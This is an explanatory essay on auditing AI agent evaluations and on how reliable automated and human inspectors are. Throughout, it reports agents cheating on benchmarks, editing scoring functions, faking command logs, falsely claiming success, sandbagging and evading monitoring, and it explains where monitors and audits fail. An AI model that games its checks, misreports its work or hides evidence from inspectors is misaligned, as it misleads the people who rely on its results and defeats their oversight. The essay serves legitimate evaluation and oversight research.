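The middle column matters because an agent's account of its own work is weak evidence. In the installation example from Lang and colleagues, the agent decided which error messages reached the log, so a log without errors meant little. A log kept by the host (the software that runs the agent and passes its requests to the tools) doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, as long as the agent can't edit it. The record should still include the agent's messages as evidence of what it claimed.

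### Four checks on a recorded pass

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) used records like these to check scores that agents had already received. Most of the study concerns Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, each with a grading script. Five agents attempted 108 of its tasks, and each run then went through four checks.

The researchers first reran the grading script on the files the agent had left, which they could do for 97 of the tasks. Between 2 and 9 of each agent's recorded passes failed the second time. Chance in the grading can't explain this, because a script run five times on the same files always gave the same verdict. The saved files or the conditions under which the script ran probably differed from the original ones. The fault may be in the record rather than the agent's work, but either way the record no longer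 supports the pass.

Next, the researchers traced where each answer came from. Their software looks for each value in the agent's answer in the output of code the agent ran, the material it read, and the text it typed. A run may count as "gamed" if a value appears in neither the code's output nor the material, or if the agent copied a value that the task required it to calculate. A model judge decides unclear cases by a majority of three votes. The software and judge marked 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22 recorded passes as gamed, and 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21. The researchers read all 49 GPT-5.6 Sol runs marked as gamed, including those that had failed, and agreed with every verdict.

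This check finds correct answers without a traceable calculation, and "gamed" is a strong word for that. The model may have remembered the value, guessed it, or worked it out in its reasoning without running any code.

The researchers then compared the agent's final message with the second grading. Of the 97 runs, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed success in 17 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 55. About half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's false claims were mild, such as reporting that all checks had passed when its own figures fell slightly short. Only serious false claims count against a run. This comparison relies on the second grading, so it isn't independent evidence.

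The agents repeated 50 of the tasks five times each. A task counts as stable if all the repeats fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail). In a larger set of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once in five attempts, but only 12 every time.

GPT-5.6 Sol received full marks for annotating a genetic variant. The second grading confirmed them, and the model's claim of success was accurate. But the prompt already contained the answer the agent was required to compute, and the five repeats scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. By contrast, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 priced a set of options, the software traced all 60 values in the answer, and all five repeats received full marks.

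### How many passes were wrong?

Sediqin and colleagues call a pass "trusted" if it clears all four checks. They also applied the checks to 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work on the command line.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Left after grading again | 50 | 156 |
| Left after also requiring stable repeats | 34 | 90 |
| Left after all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

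Ten of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam failed the audit automatically because nobody could rerun their grading scripts. That is a problem with the tasks, so the 77% of passes that failed the audit can't all be counted as wrong. Excluding those ten, the trusted share is 25.7%.

An unstable pass isn't necessarily wrong either. If an agent prices the options correctly today but would fail tomorrow, today's prices are still correct. Instability matters a lot to someone deciding whether to give the agent more work, but much less to someone who only wants to use this result. On Terminal-Bench, instability was the most common problem, affecting 68 of the 180 passes, so the 42.2% largely measures how often agents can repeat a success.

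A narrower count would include only passes with positive evidence against them, where either the second grading contradicted the pass or the software and judge marked it as gamed. The study gives these two counts for each agent but not their overlap, so between 28 and 45 of the 84 passes (33% to 54%) had at least one of these problems. Even this range isn't the share of approvals that were wrong, because an answer can be right even if nobody computed it.

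A trusted pass can also be wrong. Gemini 3.6 Flash got full marks on one task and then scored zero on all five repeats, yet the pass counts as trusted because the stability check only compares the repeats with one another. Grading again with the same script also repeats the script's mistakes, so a bad patch that passes an overly lenient test suite will pass it again.

The stability check did not give very consistent results. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25% of the 87 tasks, but when it repeated 50 of those tasks in a separate round, they varied on 46%. A random selection of 50 should have included about 13 unstable tasks, but 23 were unstable in the new round.

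The tracing needs an answer key, which is the larger difficulty for work that has none. The software uses the reference answer to identify which of the many values in the output to trace. The grading scripts also compare the work with expert references. Without an answer key, a team could still repeat the run and compare the agent's claims with the host's log, but it would have to decide for itself which output values mattered.

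### Scores that changed after inspection

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Dreadnode examined how much cheating inflates scores on Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They gave 23 puzzles to 22 models under three sets of instructions and inspected all 1,518 runs with a combination of a model judge, a pattern-matching program and human review.

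Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average. The researchers then removed 78 of the 210 passes for signs of cheating, mostly because the agent had searched the web for a published solution. That lowered the average to 26.1%. GPT-5.4 went from 10 passes to 2.

Earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating. One by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it in about 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to counting failed attempts as well, but that can't explain the gap between 3.4% and their 37.1%, since both are shares of successful runs. Their other two explanations are more plausible. They counted any search for the solution as cheating, even if it found nothing, and their agents had no instructions against it. With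 the strictest instructions, the share of successful runs with signs of cheating fell to 5.9%, not far from the earlier 3.4%.

Whether the agents cheated in the runs without instructions is debatable, because they had a web search tool and nobody had told them not to look for solutions. But a pass that came from a published solution is weak evidence that the model can break into a system nobody has written about, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

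The 26.1% is probably lower than what the models could achieve honestly. Inspection can show that a pass was unearned, but not whether the agent would have solved the puzzle without the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles without instructions, only 8 of them cleanly. When the prompt told it to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly. Across all models, the clean rate rose to 36.0% with this prompt.

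Each model attempted each puzzle only once under each set of instructions, so small differences between models mean little. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could make two runs of the same model differ by about four puzzles. In a summary on the company's blog, Kouremetis (2026) wrote that the instructions had increased cheating in four models, but according to the full paper, such increases could be noise.

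The same problem can make a score almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that it completes half the time. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. The estimate depends on what happens to those runs:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
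|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

These estimates measure different things. Counting cheating as failure estimates how long a task the model completes within the rules, given its tendency to break them, which is useful to someone who wants to use the model as it is. Someone worried about the model's capabilities might find the resulting 11.3 hours too low, because GPT-5.6 Sol, like Claude Opus 4.8, could perhaps have done some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids counting them either way, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets a passing score, whether or not it cheats.

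METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond others of the time, relying partly on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Reading transcripts to find faults in the benchmark

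When an agent passes in a strange way or fails for no clear reason, the benchmark may be at fault. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had language models search transcripts for four kinds of flaw: answers the agent could find, broken tools, answers that were easy to guess, and unclear instructions about answer format. People then checked a sample of the results.

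Researchers found several faults in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. In one task, the agent had to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the resulting graph. GPT-5.4 read the labels from the plotting code without running the programs. The labels were correct, so the answer passed, but the run didn't show that the agent could reproduce the paper's results. In other tasks, the grader could reject correct answers. When the expected answer was "blue", it rejected "light blue" and the numerical code for a matching colour.

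The transcripts from SWE-bench Verified showed a similar mixture. Some bug reports already contained the fix, and some agents found the human patch in the project's history. Other reports left out requirements that the tests enforced.

A reviewer could find many of these faults by reading only the tasks and grading code, but transcripts show which ones agents run into. Mohl and colleagues cite BenchGuard, an automatic auditor that found 83.3% of the known faults in one scientific benchmark without transcripts and 91.7% with them. On another benchmark, where only summaries of the transcripts were available, adding them had an inconsistent effect, which is a reason to keep the full text. OpenAI also used models' attempts and the records of their failures to flag tasks for review in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

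Transcripts are less useful for finding faults in the scoring code or the test environment, which may leave no trace in what the agent sees. Some behavior that they do show is hard to classify. In a CVE-Bench security task, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it seemed to remember from training. The key was public knowledge, and neither the human reviewer nor the two models searching the transcripts could confidently determine whether using it was a fault.

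### Requiring evidence for a claim

An evaluator can require the record to contain the evidence that a good answer would rest on, instead of looking for signs of trouble. Flynt (2026) tested this in *GroundEval* on questions about a simulated company with two months of messages, tickets and documents. Before scoring, a person approves a list of what the agent must check and what it may read. A program then compares the list with the recorded tool calls.

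One question was whether someone had created a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie on a certain date. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and confidently answered that it didn't exist. Flynt gave the question and the answer to two language models, which scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85. One praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity on that date. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the search 0.273. For this kind of question, the answer counts for 30% and the search for 70%, so the combined score was 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191.

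Comparing the judges with the log is unfair to the judges, who saw neither the log nor the documents. The answer's score of 0 also relied on an answer key, the simulation's own record of events. But the low search score required only a list of the places to look, which a team can often write without an answer key and without knowing whether the page exists.

A correct "no" is poor evidence that an agent searched, so its search is worth examining even when the answer is right. On questions of this kind, an agent scored 0.487 for its answers with no access to the company's documents and 0.359 when it could search them.

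An agent can also check a fact that later changes. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built tasks of this kind in *EnvOS*. In one, an agent books a clinic appointment, and the session's location changes after the agent first sees it. If the agent then books the wrong session, the agent may be at fault. But the change may also have happened too early, the updated page may never have reached the agent, or the grader may have made a mistake.

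EnvOS therefore keeps separate records of what the application did, what the model received, what the agent did and what the database contained when the agent committed to its choice. It uses them to decide first whether the test was valid, then whether the agent succeeded. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks when the final page gave no extra information, in 2 of 16 when it included a reminder and a link to the original record, and in 15 of 16 when it displayed the new location. Because the logs show that the change took place and what the agent received, the failures are evidence about the agent. The logs don't show whether the agent understood what it received.

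A second program, written separately, then recalculates the verdict from the stored evidence. Kadu and colleagues tested this arrangement on records with deliberate errors. It accepted none of the 26 corrupted records in one set as clean. In another set, from outside the system, it caught 25 of 39 and missed the other 14, while simple checks of the logs caught only 4.

### When the record itself misleads

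An audit trail can't show events that nobody logged. GroundEval records only what passes through the tools it monitors. If a developer puts a document directly into the prompt, the log will show no search for it, and the agent may appear to have answered without evidence.

A complete record can still produce misleading labels. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that was sometimes wrong. A program then labelled each run, for example by whether the agent had verified the calculator's results. It counted a result as verified if the agent entered the same calculation again.

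In one run, the calculator gave 5 as the product of 2 and 3. Claude Opus 4.8 carried on with 6, without mentioning the error or using the calculator again, and got the right final answer. The program correctly labeled the run "not verified" under its rule, but a reader would probably take that to mean the agent had trusted the calculator, when it had overruled it. Agents silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the calculator errors where the program could tell which value they went on to use. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an agent stuck in a loop repeats its calculations and so appears to be checking them.

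People also found the verification label hard to apply, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.29 in the study's human review. This is partly because it's unclear whether "verification" includes an agent noticing an error just by thinking.

Labels can also hide how a run ended. The model nemotron-3-ultra solved 20 of 30 problems and ran out of steps on the other 10. An ordinary score would count those 10 as failures, though the model gave no wrong answers. In a separate chemistry test, a Llama model left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 runs, but in 17 of those it stated the correct value elsewhere in its reply. Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing each label with the evidence for it, whether the question applied to that run, whether something cut the run short, and any human corrections.

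An agent can also leave a record that looks better than its work. Sediqin and colleagues tested their tracing software by inserting correct answers into runs the software had cleared. When the inserted value had no apparent source, the software flagged 36 of 38 runs. When code had written the value during the run, it flagged only 2 of 45, because the value appeared in the output of executed code, just as a calculated one would. Their reported rates of gamed runs may therefore be too low, especially for agents that work mostly through code.

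### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. He gives the example of an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model without learning about the benchmark's leaked solutions and hidden requirements.

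Ganhotra's audit trail describes the benchmark more than the individual run. It would report how people reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, what the makers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are known to be cleaner than the rest, it would include a separate score for those alone. He wants the same rules for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark but did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them. He also criticises OpenAI for publishing its SWE-bench audit findings without the labels for each task.

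These disclosures would help, but they wouldn't have revealed the cheating in Dreadnode's study, where agents looked up the answers, which they could do even if the puzzles were sound. Someone has to inspect the runs to find that, and this takes most of the work. Dreadnode's 1,518 runs contain about 5.6 billion tokens, and Mohl and colleagues note that a single task in some evaluations can take up to a billion. Running every task five times also makes the evaluation about five times as expensive.

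Publishing the record has other drawbacks. Transcripts often contain the tasks and their solutions, so publishing them makes future models more likely to train on them. A list of hidden requirements would be fairer to the agents, but it would also show developers exactly what the tests check for. Beyond benchmarks, a company's records may include customers' private data. An outside auditor could inspect the records confidentially and publish only the corrected score, though readers would then have to trust the auditor. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol partly worked this way, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on its confidential information.

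Once someone has inspected the runs, publishing a second score takes little extra work. A leaderboard could print 26.1% and 41.5% together, or all three of METR's estimates, without releasing any transcripts. Readers could at least see how much the result depends on the treatment of suspicious runs.

Inspection may become less reliable if developers train agents on its results. Kadu and colleagues suggest using their environments for reinforcement learning, with the automatic verdicts as rewards. Training would then reinforce any errors the checks missed. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

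## How much inspection is enough, and who checks the inspector?

Inspection takes time, so most teams can inspect only a sample of runs. If 5% of an evaluator's approvals are wrong, the chance that 59 randomly chosen approvals are all correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A team that inspects those 59 therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

| Wrong share of approvals | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding a mistake |
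|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many approvals there are in total. A sample of 59 works about as well for ten million approvals as for ten thousand.

If a team inspects 100 approvals and finds no mistakes, up to about 3% of all approvals could still be wrong. At a 3% error rate, a sample of 100 would contain no mistakes just under 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Dividing 3 by the number of inspections approximates this upper bound, so 300 clean inspections give a bound of 1%. If the team finds 5 mistakes in 100, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to 11%.

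### Rejections and suspicious runs

Inspecting approvals shows what share of them are wrong. It doesn't show the false approval rate, which is the share of failed runs that the evaluator approved, because some failed runs are among the rejections. The evaluator in the earlier table approved 50 of 100 runs, 12 of them wrongly. If 48 of its 50 rejections were right, it approved 12 of 60 failures, or 20%. If only 25 of the rejections were right, it approved 12 of 37 failures, or 32%, and the agent succeeded in 63% of its runs instead of 40%. The team has to inspect some rejections to tell these cases apart.

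Inspecting suspicious runs more often also makes sense, as long as the team corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose an evaluator approves 1,000 runs, and in 100 of them the agent edited a test file. The team inspects 50 of these 100 and 50 of the other 900. It finds 20 wrong approvals among the 50 inspected runs with edited tests and 1 among the other 50.

Of the 100 inspected approvals, 21 were wrong, but the share of all approvals that are wrong is much lower than 21%. Each inspected run with edited tests represents 2 such runs, while each of the other inspected runs represents 18. The estimate is therefore 20 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 58 wrong approvals in 1,000, or 5.8%.

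A random sample of 100 would have contained about 6 mistakes instead of 21, so the uneven sample is much better for learning how runs go wrong. It is only slightly better for estimating the overall mistake rate, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points instead of 2.2. One more mistake among the ordinary runs would have raised the estimate to 7.6%.

All of this assumes that the inspector recognises a wrong outcome. An inspector who looks only at the booking, for example, will never find a wrong departure time. If the inspector misses half of the wrong outcomes, 59 inspections give only a 78% chance of finding one, and 100 clean inspections are compatible with 6% of outcomes being wrong.

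### Inspection as a deterrent

Inspection can also change how people behave. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of *costly state verification*, a borrower knows how much a project has earned, but the lender can find out only by paying for an audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the lender audits only when the borrower claims they can't pay it. A borrower who repays in full has nothing to gain by lying about the profit, so an audit would waste money.

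Inspections should target the claims that would be worth faking. A borrower has reason to fake bad news, but an agent that wants approval usually has reason to fake good news. Inspections meant as a deterrent should therefore concentrate on approvals, though the team also needs to inspect some rejections to measure error rates.

*Inspection games*, which mathematicians developed in the 1960s to study arms control, deal with random checks. Suppose a contractor can save $400 by skipping part of a job. Skipped work costs the client $1,000 if nobody notices. An inspection costs the client $100 and always reveals skipped work. A contractor who is caught has to fix it and loses $1,600 overall.

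| | Client inspects | Client doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor does the work | Client −$100, contractor $0 | Client $0, contractor $0 |
| Contractor skips work | Client −$100, contractor −$1,600 | Client −$1,000, contractor +$400 |

If the client always inspected, the contractor would do the work and the inspections would waste money, but if the client never inspected, the contractor would skip work. So in equilibrium, both act at random. The client inspects 20% of jobs, which reduces the contractor's average gain from skipping work to 0.8 × $400 − 0.2 × $1,600 = $0. The contractor skips work on 10% of jobs, so an inspection saves the client 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 on average, which is what it costs.

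Increasing the contractor's loss to $3,600 would halve the inspections but leave the cheating rate at 10%, because that rate depends only on the client's costs. The client would do better to commit in advance to inspecting slightly more than 20% of jobs. Skipping work would then lose the contractor money on average, so a sensible contractor would stop.

### What fails with a trained model

The contractor behaves well to avoid a future loss, but a trained model's behaviour depends largely on what training rewarded, so a penalty that is stated but never applied in training may have no effect. Catching the model misbehaving after release won't change its behaviour either, unless someone retrains it or tells it about the result.

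Developers can apply the penalty during training instead. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) analyses training in which a weak check scores every attempt and a stronger one audits some of them. Suppose a reward hack gets a reward of 1 when it should get 0, and the stronger check audits 10% of attempts. If each hack it catches gets −9, the average reward for hacking is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, the same as if every hack had been scored correctly. With audits of only 1%, the penalty would have to be −99, and the model would rarely encounter it.

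The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, examine agents that understand how they will be audited. They find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

- The evidence survives the agent's attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't find out in advance whether an audit will take place.
- The penalty can be larger than the loss of the reward for the task.

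The last condition is easier to meet with a model than with a person, because the developer writes the training objective and penalties on a model aren't limited by its savings. But if an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains by cheating, no penalty or audit rate will deter every type of agent. More auditing can even reduce the chance of catching the agents that still cheat, because it gives them more reason to hide their cheating.

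Gans and Holden apply this to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, and some found ways to make the command log show things they hadn't done. OpenAI's grader ran no such check. The evidence of the main violation survived, but the other two conditions failed. The agents expected disqualification at worst, so they risked losing only the credit for the task. On tasks they couldn't solve honestly, they would get no credit for stopping either, so they had nothing to lose by cheating. Some credit for stopping would have given them something to lose.

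This working paper has not been peer reviewed. Gans and Holden assume that agents weigh costs and benefits correctly, and they acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change which action a real model prefers.

### One correct flag in six

People can read only a small part of what AI agents produce. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), people at Anthropic read about thirty summaries a week from the company's monitoring of its internal coding agents. OpenAI has a model review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

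Suppose an automated inspector reads 10,000 runs, of which 2% are bad. It flags 98% of the bad runs, but also 10% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| Good runs | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,176 | 8,824 | 10,000 |

Only 196 of the 1,176 flags, or one in six, are right. The inspector is still useful, because people can read 1,176 runs instead of 10,000 and miss only four bad ones. But someone who treated each flag as proof would wrongly accuse the agent 980 times. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 2%.

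A 2% rate of bad runs is realistic for some behaviours. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common.

The rate of reward hacking also depends on the model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which it ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates come from test scenarios, not everyday work. With the same inspector, about 7% of flags would be correct at the lower rate and 94% at the higher one.

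### Models as inspectors

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports a pilot study using transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. It tested five models as inspectors, two from METR's original study and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best inspectors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most sandbagging cases were artificial, since researchers typically produce them by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning.

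OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report that appears to cover the same pilot, says GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If 2% of runs are bad, this ratio implies that only about 3% of good runs were flagged, yet most of the flags are wrong.

Some of the cases were easy. Every inspector caught the one in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its program so that it always gave a passing grade, and had explained the trick in its reasoning.

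Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't good enough when it's important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. They are useful for estimating only if the team knows the false alarm rate quite precisely. In the example above, Rogan and Gladen's correction recovers the true rate of bad runs: (0.1176 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10) = 2%. If the team assumes the inspector flags 10% of good runs but it actually flags 11%, the same calculation gives 3.1%. If it actually flags 9%, the result is 0.9%.

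### Cheating or just failing?

A failed run can score well because the agent cheated or because the evaluator missed its honest mistakes. These two problems need different remedies. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) tested whether models can tell cheating from honest mistakes.

In this study, an agent had to match orders to delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. Suppose there are six orders and the agent handles only three correctly. It can get full marks by deleting the other three from the list or by marking them complete without doing them. It also gets full marks if it tries all six, makes mistakes in three, and marks them all complete. In each case the score is 100% and the true progress is 50%, so the gap can't be used to tell cheating from honest mistakes. To determine whether the agent had cheated, Kezendirane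 replayed each run and undid the suspicious action to see whether the score fell.

An agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, produced 60 runs. It tried to cheat in 14 of them, and another 35 were honest failures. The inspectors read the log of each run and a summary of every change the agent had made.

| Inspector | Attempts to cheat caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
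| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look only for the two known tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for any action that inflates the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to look for any action that inflates the score | 9 | 1 |
| Simple program that checks for the two known tricks | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt made the Llama model either flag too much or miss too much. Gemini did better, but 14 attempts are too few to say by how much. The simple program did best because Kezendirane already knew which tricks to look for.

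The study also included scripted runs with a trick that neither the prompts nor the program covered. The agent completed two of the four required orders and then added two that nobody had asked for, which raised its score from 50% to 67%. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, although it usually described the extra orders correctly. The program also missed them all, as expected.

The small Llama model, given only the log, flagged all 25 cases of cheating and none of 25 similar honest failures. But all of its explanations wrongly said the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who checked those explanations against the log might have dismissed all 25 correct flags. The study covers only one artificial task and one new trick, so it doesn't show how often inspectors miss unfamiliar cheating elsewhere.

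### RH-Detect

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking and used six of them to test models as inspectors. Each model read 5,021 pieces of work, one at a time, and estimated the probability that each was a reward hack. The researchers used 50% as the cut-off for a flag. The table leaves out a sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before the test was complete. AUROC measures how well an inspector's scores separate hacks from honest work, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

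| Inspector | AUROC | Honest work flagged | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

Hacks are much more common in these datasets than in most real work. If only 2% of 10,000 runs were bad and Gemini caught all 200, its 2.2% false alarm rate would still flag about 216 good runs.

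MALT and TRACE contain long records of agents using tools, which are probably closest to the work that companies need to inspect. The four strongest inspectors caught a smaller share of the hacks in these two datasets than in the others, by 25 to 28 percentage points. Quan and colleagues caution that length may not be the reason, because the datasets differ in several ways.

The test also left out anything longer than 32,000 tokens, whereas the transcripts in METR's Hugging Face investigation were often millions of tokens long. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Martin and Roger in which models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

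One way to handle long transcripts is to have a model pick out suspicious passages for a second look. Quan and colleagues tried this on 800 examples. Qwen's AUROC was 0.977 with the full text and 0.958 when it chose its own passages, but 0.879 when the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose them. The final inspector can't judge passages that an earlier model left out.

Training an inspector on known hacks had mixed results. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, holding out each dataset in turn. Training improved the model's performance on five of the six held-out datasets but lowered its AUROC on School of Reward Hacks from 0.869 to 0.729. A team therefore can't assume that training an inspector on public examples will make it better at checking the team's own runs.

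### How to test an inspector

Reading a random sample of the flagged runs shows what share of the flags are right. Finding out what the inspector missed is much harder. In the example with 10,000 runs, only 4 of the 8,824 unflagged runs are bad, so someone would have to read about 4,650 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one. If they read 300 and found no bad runs, up to about 1% of the unflagged runs, or 88, could still be bad. Since the inspector flagged 196 bad runs, the sample would show only that it catches at least 196 of 284, or 69%.

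Planting bad runs takes less work. If the inspector catches 98 of 100, the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 93% to 99%, though again only for the kinds of bad run the team planted. Kezendirane's results suggest including honest failures that resemble cheating, as well as tricks that the inspector's instructions don't cover.

A test of an inspector should be blind. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audits Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but the test included only five models, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing.

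Researchers can also test whether an inspector notices when training starts to go wrong. Wang and colleagues tested an agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking. They had added flaws of their own design to a judge, so they could work out roughly when the hacking began and compare that with the agent's answer.

Some bad behaviour is visible only across several runs. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read one run at a time will miss it. A test of the inspector should therefore include cases such as a refund split across several conversations.

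Human inspectors need testing too. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn that people reviewing code tend to accept the agent's own explanation of it, according to Help Net Security's report on their analysis. A team could measure this by giving the explanation to only half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted faults each half finds.

Without such tests, a reported rate of misbehaviour may be only a minimum. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity runs. The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

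### Where the checking can stop

If every inspector needed another inspector, the checking would never end. Adding a second model also helps less if it misses the same problems as the first. When METR used AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, it noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and a second copy of the model might well do the same.

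A chain of checks is usually better if it ends with evidence from outside the chain, such as a bank record showing that a refund arrived. Collecting this evidence for every run takes too much work, but a team can collect it for a small random sample and use the results to estimate how often the inspector is wrong.

One reason to stop inspecting is that reading a run can cost more than it saves. Suppose reading a run costs $10, and finding a bad one prevents a loss of $5,000. In the example above, reading a flagged run prevents an average loss of about $833, while reading an unflagged one prevents about $2.27. The team should read every flagged run, but only a sample of the unflagged ones to test the inspector. If finding a bad run prevented a loss of $50,000, reading every unflagged run would be worth it too.

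A team can also stop inspecting when another check wouldn't change its decision. Suppose it will use an agent only if fewer than 10% of approvals are wrong, and 100 random inspections have found no mistakes. The upper bound on that share is 3% if the inspector misses nothing, and it would reach 10% only if the inspector missed 70% of wrong approvals. If the team has good evidence that its inspector misses no more than 30%, the bound is about 4.3%, and the team can go ahead. If the team needed the share to be below 4%, it would have to inspect more runs or find a better inspector.
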